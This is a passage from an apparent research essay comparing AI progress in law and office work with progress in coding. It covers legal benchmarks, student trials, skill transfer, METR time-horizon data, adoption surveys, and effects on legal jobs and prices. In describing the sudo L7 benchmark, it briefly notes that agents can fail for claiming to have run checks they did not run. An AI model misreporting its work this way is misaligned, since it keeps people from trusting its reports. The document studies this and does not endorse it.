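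The comparison has several weaknesses. The lawyers may have lost marks for short answers that reached the right conclusion but left out parts of the reference answer. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) argues that the lawyers would have done much better with a strong incentive and a supervising partner who kept sending them back to look again. It also notes that at least one large vendor took part and then withdrew its results. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, all the market leaders were missing. Their absence makes the results less useful for choosing a product, but it doesn't explain how the remaining products beat the lawyers.

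In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, 16 professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind that students ask in contracts courses, then judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers. They preferred the AI answer to the professor's 75.33% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors'. Textbooks and published cases on contract law are plentiful, so this is close to a best case for AI.

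The strict benchmarks and the human comparisons can both be right. A model may write a better answer than most lawyers and still omit something that an expert with four hours to prepare the question would include.

### Lawyers working with AI

Few firms would let AI work unsupervised, so it also matters how well lawyers work with it. Researchers have tested this in randomised trials, mostly with law students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an early trial with 59 students and GPT-4. AI made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

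*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial mentioned earlier, in which 127 students completed six assignments using o1-preview, a legal research product called Vincent AI or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of four of the assignments, by about 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent AI, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Students with AI also finished most assignments sooner.

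The gains were mainly in litigation work. Neither tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement, the only contract the students had to draft. There was also little evidence that AI made the work more accurate, rather than just clearer and better organised. Assignments written with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations in total, while those written with Vincent AI contained three, about as many as those written without AI, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025).

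A later trial tested whether students who rely on AI understand the law less well. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes how about 100 University of Minnesota students, half of whom could use AI, wrote a memo summarising a set of legal materials. All of them then answered questions about the materials and applied the law to a client's problem without AI. The AI group's summaries were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and the group also did better on the later work. The likely explanation is that a better summary gave them a better understanding of the law.

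Finally, every student used AI to revise the second memo. Weak memos tended to improve, while strong ones sometimes got worse. The researchers suggest that AI sometimes replaced careful thinking, and Schwarcz adds that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed. A simpler possible explanation is that legal grading is noisy, so some memos got a high first grade partly by luck and would probably have got a lower one the next time, even with no changes. Without a control group that revised without AI, the study could not separate this effect from the effect of AI.

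Worledge and colleagues built a more specialised tool, an AI assistant that checks debt cases against the seven requirements and highlights the passages that support each conclusion. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. It helped most where the reviewer had to search many pages, cutting errors by up to 62%. The students had more time and resources than court staff do, so the researchers consider this a conservative test.

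This assistant suits the work unusually well because the requirements are fixed, the evidence is in the case file, and the reviewer can check a highlighted passage in seconds. None of this is true when a lawyer is looking for a missing precedent.

All these trials used students, who may gain more from AI than experienced lawyers do because they have more to learn. The assignments were also short and well defined. Even so, the trials are strong evidence that AI can be useful in law well before it can complete most tasks perfectly. They also suggest that the benefit has grown as models have improved, although they used different tasks and measured quality in different ways.

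### What the tests leave out

The designers of these benchmarks chose work with answers that experts could write down in advance, so that it could be graded automatically. Legal Research Bench includes a question only if its answer is objective enough for attorneys to agree on. Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes strategy, judgement under uncertainty, advising clients, negotiation and drafting choices with no single right answer. In the supplier's case, a benchmark could easily include the question of whether the customer reported the faults in time, but not whether the supplier should have held out for more than $60,000.

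Harvey's tasks require some judgement, since the criteria cover recommendations and the seriousness of each risk. But the model gets credit for reaching the same conclusions as the rubric's author, so a memo that recommended a different but equally sensible strategy might fail. Guha and colleagues note that there is no accepted measure of how good a contract is.

In these tests, the model also receives a complete file and a clear instruction. Real clients forget facts, hide embarrassing ones and change their minds about what they want. A good lawyer notices when something is missing and asks about it. Neither Legal Research Bench nor Vals AI's comparison with lawyers allowed follow-up questions or tested whether a model hands a problem to a person when it should.

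If the argument about checkable work is right, these omissions make AI's progress in law look faster than it is. The benchmarks cover the parts of legal work that are easiest to grade, and developers can train models on similar tasks. Grupen and colleagues say developers can use Harvey's criteria directly as training rewards. A model could therefore improve rapidly on Legal Research Bench while getting no better at deciding when to settle a case. It could also improve at both, but none of these benchmarks would detect the improvement in settlement decisions.

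## Whether skill gained in coding carries over

No legal benchmark measures settlement advice, so evidence on whether training on gradable work also improves a model's advice has to come from elsewhere. Some researchers train a model on one kind of task and test it on another. Others compare how quickly scores rise in different fields, which is less direct evidence because developers train their models on many fields at once.

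The training experiments make it possible to put a number on transfer, the improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another. For transfer from task A to task B, a simple measure is

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{S_A - S_0}{S_B - S_0}$$

where $S_0$ is the model's score on B before training, $S_A$ is its score on B after training on A, and $S_B$ is its score on B after training on B itself. A value of 1 means that practice on A is as good as practice on B, and 0 means that it is useless.

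### Training on one task and testing on another

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. One copy was trained on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, and a program checked its final answers. Another was trained on 5,000 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, and its answers were scored by a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer.

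| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training helped a lot with coding, although the problems involved almost no programming. It helped less with conversation, where $T$ was 0.45 on one test and 0.71 on the other. Transfer in the opposite direction was 0.93 on MATH500 and 0.61 on the harder AIME problems.

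Training on more questions with known answers may not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B trained on 46 times as many of these questions but scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on the two conversation tests. Longer or better-formatted answers don't fully explain the gap, which was still 14 points on Arena-Hard after a correction for style.

These conversation tests come about as close as any in the transfer experiments to measuring writing quality, but another model graded them. The starting model also hadn't been trained as an assistant, so part of each gain probably came from learning to respond like one. A leading model has already learned that, so it might gain less from either kind of practice.

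Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tested whether skill gained in office work carries over to coding. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, they trained an open model on 363 long office tasks, such as combining information from spreadsheets, calendars and websites. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

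Its working habits changed too. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. A companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), attributes the gain to general habits like these, including keeping track of the overall goal and checking the finished work.

That explanation is plausible, but the result comes from a single training run. Before RL, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, so the habits may have come from those attempts.

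In a later experiment, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model on 1,700 coding tasks using only RL (*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*). Its scores rose by 5 to 20 percentage points on all six outside coding tests. Before this training, the model's typical failed attempt on one of those tests already passed 86% of the checks for the requested change. It mainly learned to finish the work by covering every requirement and making sure it hadn't broken anything.

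Legal agents have a similar weakness, since they meet most criteria but usually miss at least one. If the habit of finishing carried over from code to memos, it would help them meet the criteria they miss. The experiment included no tests outside coding, so it can't show whether this happens.

Training a model on one field can also make it slightly worse at others. Thomson, the legal model described earlier, lost four points on coding. In 2025, Toner guessed that developers would find automatic checks for a few more fields, and that broad training would then let models learn many others from small, hand-picked sets of examples, perhaps hundreds or thousands per field. She was unsure how narrow those fields would have to be, such as whether one set could cover "be a personal assistant" or developers would need a separate set for every chore.

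### A lower level or a slower rate

A field can be behind coding and still improve just as fast. Suppose the length of task that models can handle doubles every $D$ months in two fields, but is $k$ times shorter in one of them. That field is behind by

$$\text{lag} = D \log_2 k$$

and the lag stays the same for as long as the rates match. If the rates differ, the slower field falls further behind every month.

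METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, was the first systematic attempt to measure both how long a task AI can complete in different domains and how fast that length is growing. METR used public scores from nine existing benchmarks instead of running new experiments. It estimated how long the tasks take people and fitted the same kind of curve as for its own software tests. It used a different method for self-driving.

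| Field | Task length at 50% success | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful figure | No meaningful figure |

If AI could handle software tasks 50 times longer than its computer-use tasks, and that length doubled every four months, computer use was about 23 months behind software. Task length doubled more slowly in self-driving, and if both rates continued, the ratio between software and self-driving would grow about fivefold every year. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

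The study is encouraging for anyone who expects other fields to keep pace with coding, but it hardly tests the argument about law. Nearly all the benchmarks are cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar tasks. None covers the main skills of management or nursing, which METR lists as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The lag in computer use may also have had little to do with how hard the work is to check, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures on one of the benchmarks.

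Self-driving was the only field that METR measured in real use, and it improved most slowly. This fits the idea that progress is slower where errors have serious consequences and there are few chances to practice. But it is a single case, and driving is very different from writing a memo.

Many later studies report percentages, which can make equal progress look unequal. Doubling a model's odds of success raises its score from 50% to 67% on one test but from 10% to 18% on another. A field where models start low can therefore gain fewer points for a while without falling further behind.

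### Comparing like with like in software

Law and coding differ in many ways besides how easily the work can be checked. Comparing software tasks with each other removes most of the other differences, because the subject, the data and the developers' interest are much the same.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts, judging each as a whole, and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Even the four that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation. Fixing those four would have taken a person about 26 minutes each, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original programmers had spent on a task.

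That study used a small sample and an old model. In a larger study, METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three well-known projects to review 296 changes by five models, without telling them which changes came from AI. To allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those.

After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers' approval rate for AI changes was still about 24 percentage points below the rate at which the changes passed the tests. The approval rate also rose more slowly than the pass rate, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5, so this could be chance. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference in growth shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore strong evidence that AI performs worse on whole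 pieces of work than on tests, but weak evidence that it improves more slowly on them.

The gap is much bigger when an AI agent can check its own work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that in early 2026 the 50% time horizon on such software tasks was about 20 times longer than on METR's test set. The researcher had expected it to be about four times longer.

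The agent first writes a large set of tests, then keeps improving the program until it passes them. It can make many poor decisions because the tests reveal most of them and it can try again. In two projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 working years, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code was low quality.

At 2025's doubling time of about 3.5 months, a 20-fold gap means a lag of about 15 months. But the researcher expects the time horizon on these tasks to grow ever faster, since an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can in principle keep working indefinitely. That would widen the gap. By contrast, the time horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies was only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and that gap did not seem to be growing quickly.

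The 20-fold figure is one person's estimate, based on experiments with a few tasks and on other developers' demonstrations. Checking may not explain all of the difference, because the tasks that models still fail on METR's tests also tend to be less typical of software engineering and harder to do in small steps.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of judgement in software. Senior engineers wrote 60 vague requests of the kind they get at work, such as "Can we safely cache this?" Ten of them rest on a false assumption that the agent should challenge. A model judge grades the code, the agent's working and its final report, and an attempt passes only if it meets all the criteria that the engineers considered most important. More than half of these criteria have nothing to do with whether the code works; an agent can fail, for example, for claiming that it ran a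 check when it didn't.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, passed 52.2% of attempts, up from 32.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Judgement in software has improved very quickly at least once. It is unclear whether the improvement came from transfer, because developers may have trained the newer model on similar tasks.

### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to choose which ideas are worth pursuing and to tell when a result is interesting. It is hard to check because the value of an idea may not be clear for years. Redwood Research found that poor taste and judgement were the biggest obstacle to automating small AI safety projects. The researcher behind this finding thinks taste and judgement improve much more slowly than the general ability to carry out long tasks.

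Taste may come mainly from pretraining, or from RL in the same field, and may not carry over well between fields. The researcher estimates that progress from pretraining is two to three times slower than overall AI progress. These are impressions from daily use rather than measurements.

In one of the researcher's own tests, agents tried to improve on an AI research result that experts had already optimised heavily. Success was easy to check, but the agents made only between a few days' and just over a week's progress, mostly through small adjustments, because they were bad at finding good ideas. A task that takes originality can therefore be hard even with an excellent verifier.

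People who try a model's research ideas and reject them all may also miss steady progress. In a 2026 experiment, 12 models released over about three years tried to reproduce an AI safety study from 2018. Almost every attempt by models released before GPT-5 failed, so anyone who looked only for complete success would have seen a sudden jump. But the models had been meeting more of the 14 requirements since GPT-3.5.

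The early attempts were so poor that a verifier would have had almost nothing to reward, and the task would have looked unsuitable for RL. Once models could do parts of the task, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. Some tasks that seem impossible to check may just be too hard for current models. This is less reassuring about taste, because the study already existed, and nobody can write such requirements for a good idea that no one has had yet.

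### Office work, medicine and writing

The broadest comparison of AI models with people outside coding is OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Human graders compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

Gizmodo reported that in the first results, the graders rated GPT-4o's work as good as or better than the professional's on 12.4% of tasks, and GPT-5's on 38.8%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). The best score later rose to roughly 74%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025, so progress was very fast on work that mostly has no automatic check.

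The graders may have partly rewarded appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 was especially good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The instructions can also be unusually complete. One task is to draw up a stage plan for a touring band, and the instructions specify every musician's microphones, speakers and position. A real technician might have had to get those details from five different people.

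Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but compares models with each other. It reports Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a model rated $d$ points above another should win a share of comparisons equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has a rating of 1730, and Claude Opus 5.5, from September, has 1866. The newer model should therefore beat the older one about 69% of the time. This shows that models were still improving quickly, but not how they compare with professionals, because the scale includes no human ratings.

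*APEX-Agents* covers longer assignments in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In January, the best model completed 24.0% of tasks at the first attempt (*APEX-Agents*, 2026). Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, but comparing the two figures overstates the improvement. The rankings now use the average share of criteria met, so incomplete tasks can earn partial credit (Mercor, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*).

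Tasks in Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* have an average of four criteria each. If every task had exactly four, a model that met 84.2% of the criteria could have completed anywhere from 37% of tasks (if it missed one criterion on each task it failed) to 84% (if it missed all four). Even the low end is well above 24.0%. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues also revised the tasks in September and stopped rewarding noncommittal answers (*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, 2026). Models have probably improved a lot at this work, but the two scores can't show by how much.

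Scores are much lower on longer and messier projects. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four several-week projects built by experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey. For each task, a model has to find what it needs among hundreds of files, including emails and chat messages that sometimes contradict each other. In June, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

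Progress since then looks uneven. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Opus 5 is rated 1653 and Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1796, a gain of 143 points in two months. Claude Sonnet 5.5, another September model, still has the top score, 1811, although several developers have released models since. Two months is too short to call this a slowdown.

A rate of improvement is harder to find for medicine. Randomised trials mostly test old models, so they provide little evidence about this year's progress. The HealthBench gains in the rubric experiments came from training on medical questions, so they are evidence that direct training works, not that skill transfers from coding. One of those medically trained models got slightly worse at general writing.

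### Why the gap exists

A lack of automatic checks is only one possible reason why coding is ahead. The main alternatives make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Missing automatic checks | Within the same field, models do much better on checkable work |
| Developers' priorities | The work developers most want to automate improves first, and other fields catch up abruptly once developers turn to them |
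| Scarce data | Models do well wherever there are plenty of good examples, even without checks |
| Missing context | Scores fall when the information a task needs is scattered or absent |
| Harsher grading outside coding | Coding scores fall to similar levels under equally strict grading |

Harsher grading on the legal benchmark probably explains much of the difference between its top score and the top score on SWE-bench Verified. The software requests in *sudo L7* have about six decisive criteria each. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass about as many attempts as Claude Fable 5.2 did. The best legal agent meets more than 90% of its criteria, but it has to meet around 60 per task.

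This shows that coding loses most of its apparent lead when graders check more than whether the code runs. It doesn't show that AI is better at law than at software, because the criteria in *sudo L7* are the most important ones, and Heiner and colleagues built every task around a point where a leading model had failed.

The main difference between the two sets of tasks in Redwood Research's 20-fold gap is that the agent can test its own progress much better on one than on the other. Grading can't easily explain the gap, because a program scores METR's tasks too.

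*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 essay, argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, so coding gets the attention and most other work has to wait. It predicts that for a year or two public models will perform well below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, and that those tasks will then be automated rapidly.

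Developers' priorities surely help explain why AI is behind in law, since developers had good reasons to build coding tasks first. But priorities can't explain why research taste is behind, because AI companies want it more than almost anything. Nor can priorities easily explain why models write working code that maintainers reject, since developers use those models to write their own software. By the essay's own reasoning, if companies put constant pressure on AI research, a skill that lags there is probably hard to train.

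The evidence on whether scarce data limits progress is mixed. Professors usually preferred AI's answers on contract law to their colleagues', which suggests that plentiful published material can make up for the lack of an automatic check. But models passed coding tests much more often than they satisfied maintainers, even though the internet is full of good code and maintainers' comments on bad code. The effects of data and checks are also hard to separate, because RL with a verifier produces its own data.

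Missing context has a measurable effect. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found that the stronger models met about 55% of criteria when the instructions contained everything they needed, and about 40% when they had to combine five or more files. Some of that drop may occur because criteria that draw on many files are harder in other ways. But the models failed about 45% of the criteria even when the instructions contained everything, so missing context can't explain all the failures.

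Missing checks are therefore still a large part of the explanation, but it matters who can do the checking. A researcher at Redwood Research distinguishes tasks that an agent can check as it works, those that only the developer can check during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. The researcher's impression is that performance drops most when the agent can't check its own work, and that it matters much less whether the developer can check it during training.

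Office work may show the same pattern. The models that produced the best-looking documents on AA-Briefcase opened and inspected them far more often before submitting. Claude Fable 5 did this about 21 times per task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about once every ten tasks. This doesn't prove that inspecting the documents made them better, because better models may also be more careful.

If the pattern holds for law, rubrics will help less than their success in training suggests. A developer can grade a thousand practice memos with a rubric, but an agent working on the supplier's case has none. It can check its citations and recalculate the interest, but it has no similar way to check whether $60,000 was a good settlement.

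## How fast AI is spreading across professions

A profession can adopt AI before AI can check its own work, as long as people do the checking. How far adoption has gone depends on the measure:

- Firm use is the share of businesses that use AI at all.
- Worker use is the share of people who use it in their jobs, and how often.
- Task share is how much of their work they do with it.
- Economic effects are changes in output, prices, pay or employment.

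Lawyers have taken up AI almost as widely as programmers, but there is no good evidence yet that their clients pay less or win more often.

### Counting firms

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data cited in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms (UA.News, *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис*, 2026). Yet nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey in May and June said their organisations regularly used AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

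The two surveys cover very different businesses. The Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million non-farm employers of every size and counts each one equally. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people, 595 of whom worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Census data for last winter and found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Only about 10% of the businesses responded, so the results could be off if AI users were more or less willing to answer than others.

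The trend in AI use is hard to read because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A law firm that used AI only for marketing could have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. Around 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the old wording. Under the new wording, the share was between 17% and 20% from December to May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The change in wording accounts for an unknown part of that increase, but it doesn't affect the later rise to 25%.

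Firms have become good at predicting their own AI use. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% ended up doing so, according to TechInformed (2026). In the latest figures, 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. UA.News describes these firms as additional to current users, but the Census question probably includes current users. If so, firms expect a rise of only about three percentage points in half a year.

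### Lawyers and programmers

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A year earlier, the shares were 45% and 10% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, so these figures are among the more trustworthy. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in other industries.

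The best source on AI use in individual occupations is a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They ask employed participants, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The participants come from a commercial panel, not a random sample, but the economists weight the answers to match the US population.

| Quarter | Legal occupations | Computer and mathematical occupations |
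|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 17% | 54% |
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 64% |
| Q4 2025 | 67% | 73% |
| Q2 2026 | 53% | 78% |

The legal column comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the computing column comes from the same tracker. The apparent fall among legal workers in 2026 may be due to chance. Each recent survey reached about 3,500 employed people. If 1% of them worked in law, the legal figure is based on about 35 people and has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points either way. Over the last four quarters, adoption averaged 61% in law and 73% in computing, up from 19% and 54% in the second half of 2024. The gap shrank from about 35 points to 12, a change too large for chance to explain even with such small samples.

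In a survey by the trade publication Law360, *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of attorneys at law firms reported using AI at least once a week. The share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Lawyers interested in AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the growth in use is probably more reliable than the level. The most common uses were legal research, correspondence, and creating and summarising documents.

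### How much of the work

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues also ask about particular tasks. They first find out a person's occupation, then show the ten most important tasks for it from a government database. The person picks the tasks they do, and then the ones they use AI for.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% use it in only one in six. Two in five individual tasks have adoption above 20%, and none has reached 70%. Even in computing, where most people use AI, it assists only about 15% of working hours.

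AI developers also use their own records to estimate how widely AI is used across professions. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) at Google matched 15 million interactions to more than 800 occupations. Axios' *Google* (2026) reports that the interactions covered 70% of jobs, but only 21% of the average worker's tasks. Under 10% of the interactions seemed to be attempts to automate non-routine mental work. TechInformed (2026) reports that only 3% of occupations, including software testers, had activity in more than three-quarters of their tasks.

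Anthropic's study of the labour market counts a task as covered if people use Claude for it often enough at work, giving automated use full weight and assistance half weight. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%. Coverage across all computer and mathematical occupations is 33%, although an earlier study estimated that language models could in theory speed up 94% of those tasks. Some legal tasks, such as representing clients in court, are not covered.

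AI companies' chat records are a poor way to compare law with coding. People in computing account for about 30% of Claude usage but only 4% of US jobs, according to Anthropic (2026), so the company sees far more of their work. The software that sorts chats into tasks also usually can't identify the user's occupation. If a lawyer pastes in a paragraph of a brief and asks for a tighter version, the software may record it as editing rather than drafting a legal document. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, a task that belongs to occupations employing only 2.4% of workers. The records of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also disagreed with one another, and with the survey, about which tasks people use AI for, and no two of these four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

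### Time saved and money made

In the second quarter of 2026, people in legal occupations reported that AI saved them 3.5% of their working hours, and people in computing reported 4.8% (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). Both averages include people who don't use AI. Dividing by the share who do gives about 6.6% for legal users and 6.2% for computing users, or roughly two and a half hours of a 40-hour week for each group.

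That similarity is surprising, given how much better AI is at coding, but some of it may come from the survey's design. Users choose from ranges of hours saved per week, and the top range is "more than 4", so a programmer who saved 15 hours and a lawyer who saved five would give the same answer. Users also have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and the legal figure comes from the same small sample.

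The savings are much smaller than those in the randomised trials of law students, partly because a trial measures only the task AI helps with. If a task takes up 15% of the week and a tool cuts that time by a quarter, the tool saves less than 4% of the week.

The savings are harder still to find in company accounts. Of McKinsey's respondents, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had affected their organisation's operating profit at all, about the same as in 2025. Most of those describing their own use of AI were executives or senior managers, who may not know how much time their staff save but can probably estimate the effect on profit better than junior employees can. About 20% of respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI.

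Saving time raises profit only if people use that time for something valuable. An associate who finishes a memo early may polish it, start another or go home. Gallup found a similar gap in May. Among employees of organisations that had introduced AI, 65% said it had helped their productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

Legal prices show little sign of savings from AI so far. Curl and colleagues report that the median partner at a large US law firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, up 5.1% from 2023, after a 5.4% rise the year before. But most lawyers who use AI started later than that, and the total bill for a piece of work could fall even as hourly rates rise.

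### Jobs and hiring

The most worrying employment evidence comes from a 2025 study of records from the payroll company ADP, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment fell by 6% to 16% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they attribute the fall more to slower hiring than to dismissals.

Anthropic looked for the same effect in a government survey of households. Since the release of ChatGPT, unemployment has not risen measurably among the most exposed quarter of workers compared with workers who have no exposure. The method would have detected a difference of about one percentage point. But hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into exposed occupations was 14% lower on average than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. Older workers saw no such fall. Some of the young people may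 have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. Anthropic also describes a 2025 study by Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, which found nothing unusual in how the mix of occupations was changing.

More recent estimates show a small effect on employment. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI eliminates 25,000 US jobs a month through substitution and adds 9,000 where it helps workers, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of about 16,000 jobs is around 0.01% of US payrolls. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that AI had led to job cuts at only 2% of firms in the Census data, although firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to have cut jobs. McKinsey found that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% in 2026 said it had done so.

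Announced layoffs are a much noisier measure. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. These swings don't reflect changes in AI's abilities, because the numbers depend on a few large announcements and on what employers choose to blame.

None of these studies isolates lawyers. The US government expects the number of lawyers to grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034, according to the AI Work Index. It expects the number of computer programmers, a narrower group than software developers, to fall by 6% over the same period, according to TechInformed. These forecasts fit the idea that coding is ahead, but Anthropic points out that such forecasts have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends.

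Law firms could cut junior hiring first, because AI is best at the work juniors do. Roberts and Wilkins (2026), in *The training crisis*, argue that lawyers also acquire judgement by doing this work, which includes document review, research and first drafts. Any one firm can save money by automating it and hiring trained lawyers from rivals, but if every firm does so, nobody trains new lawyers. The profession would then have fewer people able to spot a wrong clause just as AI's mistakes became subtler. Roberts and Wilkins have no hiring data to support this argument. They also concede that nobody has shown that associates learn much from late-night document review, and that simulations and closer mentoring might replace some of the lost practice.

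### Why cheaper legal work may not help clients

Curl and colleagues argue that even if AI makes lawyers much more productive, clients may not benefit. Their argument is part of "AI as Normal Technology", Kapoor and Narayanan's general framework for AI, which holds that institutions largely determine how quickly a technology changes the world, however capable it is. Curl and colleagues distinguish legal outputs, such as briefs and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute or a completed deal. AI makes outputs cheaper, but three obstacles may keep it from making outcomes cheaper.

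The first obstacle is the rules on who may practise law. US states forbid people without a licence to apply the law to someone's circumstances, and doing so is a felony in some states. It is unclear how these rules apply to AI. The legal document company LegalZoom has faced lawsuits over them since at least 2011. Upsolve, a charity, wanted to train volunteers to help people in New York answer debt claims on a form that lists defences such as "laches" (the claimant's delay in bringing the case). A federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protected this help, but an appeals court overturned the ruling. Most states also bar non-lawyers from owning a share of a law firm, which makes it harder for new kinds of legal business to raise money.

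The second obstacle is that litigation is a contest. If both sides can write better briefs at half the cost, neither gains an advantage. A standard economic model of contests shows how far this can go. Suppose the supplier in the earlier example buys $x$ units of legal work, the customer buys $y$, and the supplier's chance of winning the disputed sum $J$ is

$$P = \frac{x}{x+y}$$

If each unit costs both sides $c$, each does best by buying

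$$x = y = \frac{J}{4c}, \qquad \text{which costs} \qquad c\,x = \frac{J}{4}$$

In this model, the price of legal work doesn't affect how much each side spends. With $80,000 at stake, each side spends $20,000. If AI halves the price, both sides buy twice as much legal work.

| Who uses AI to halve the cost of legal work | Supplier's chance of winning | Each side spends | Supplier's expected gain after costs |
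|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Only the supplier | 67% | $17,800 | $35,600 |
| Both | 50% | $20,000 | $20,000 |

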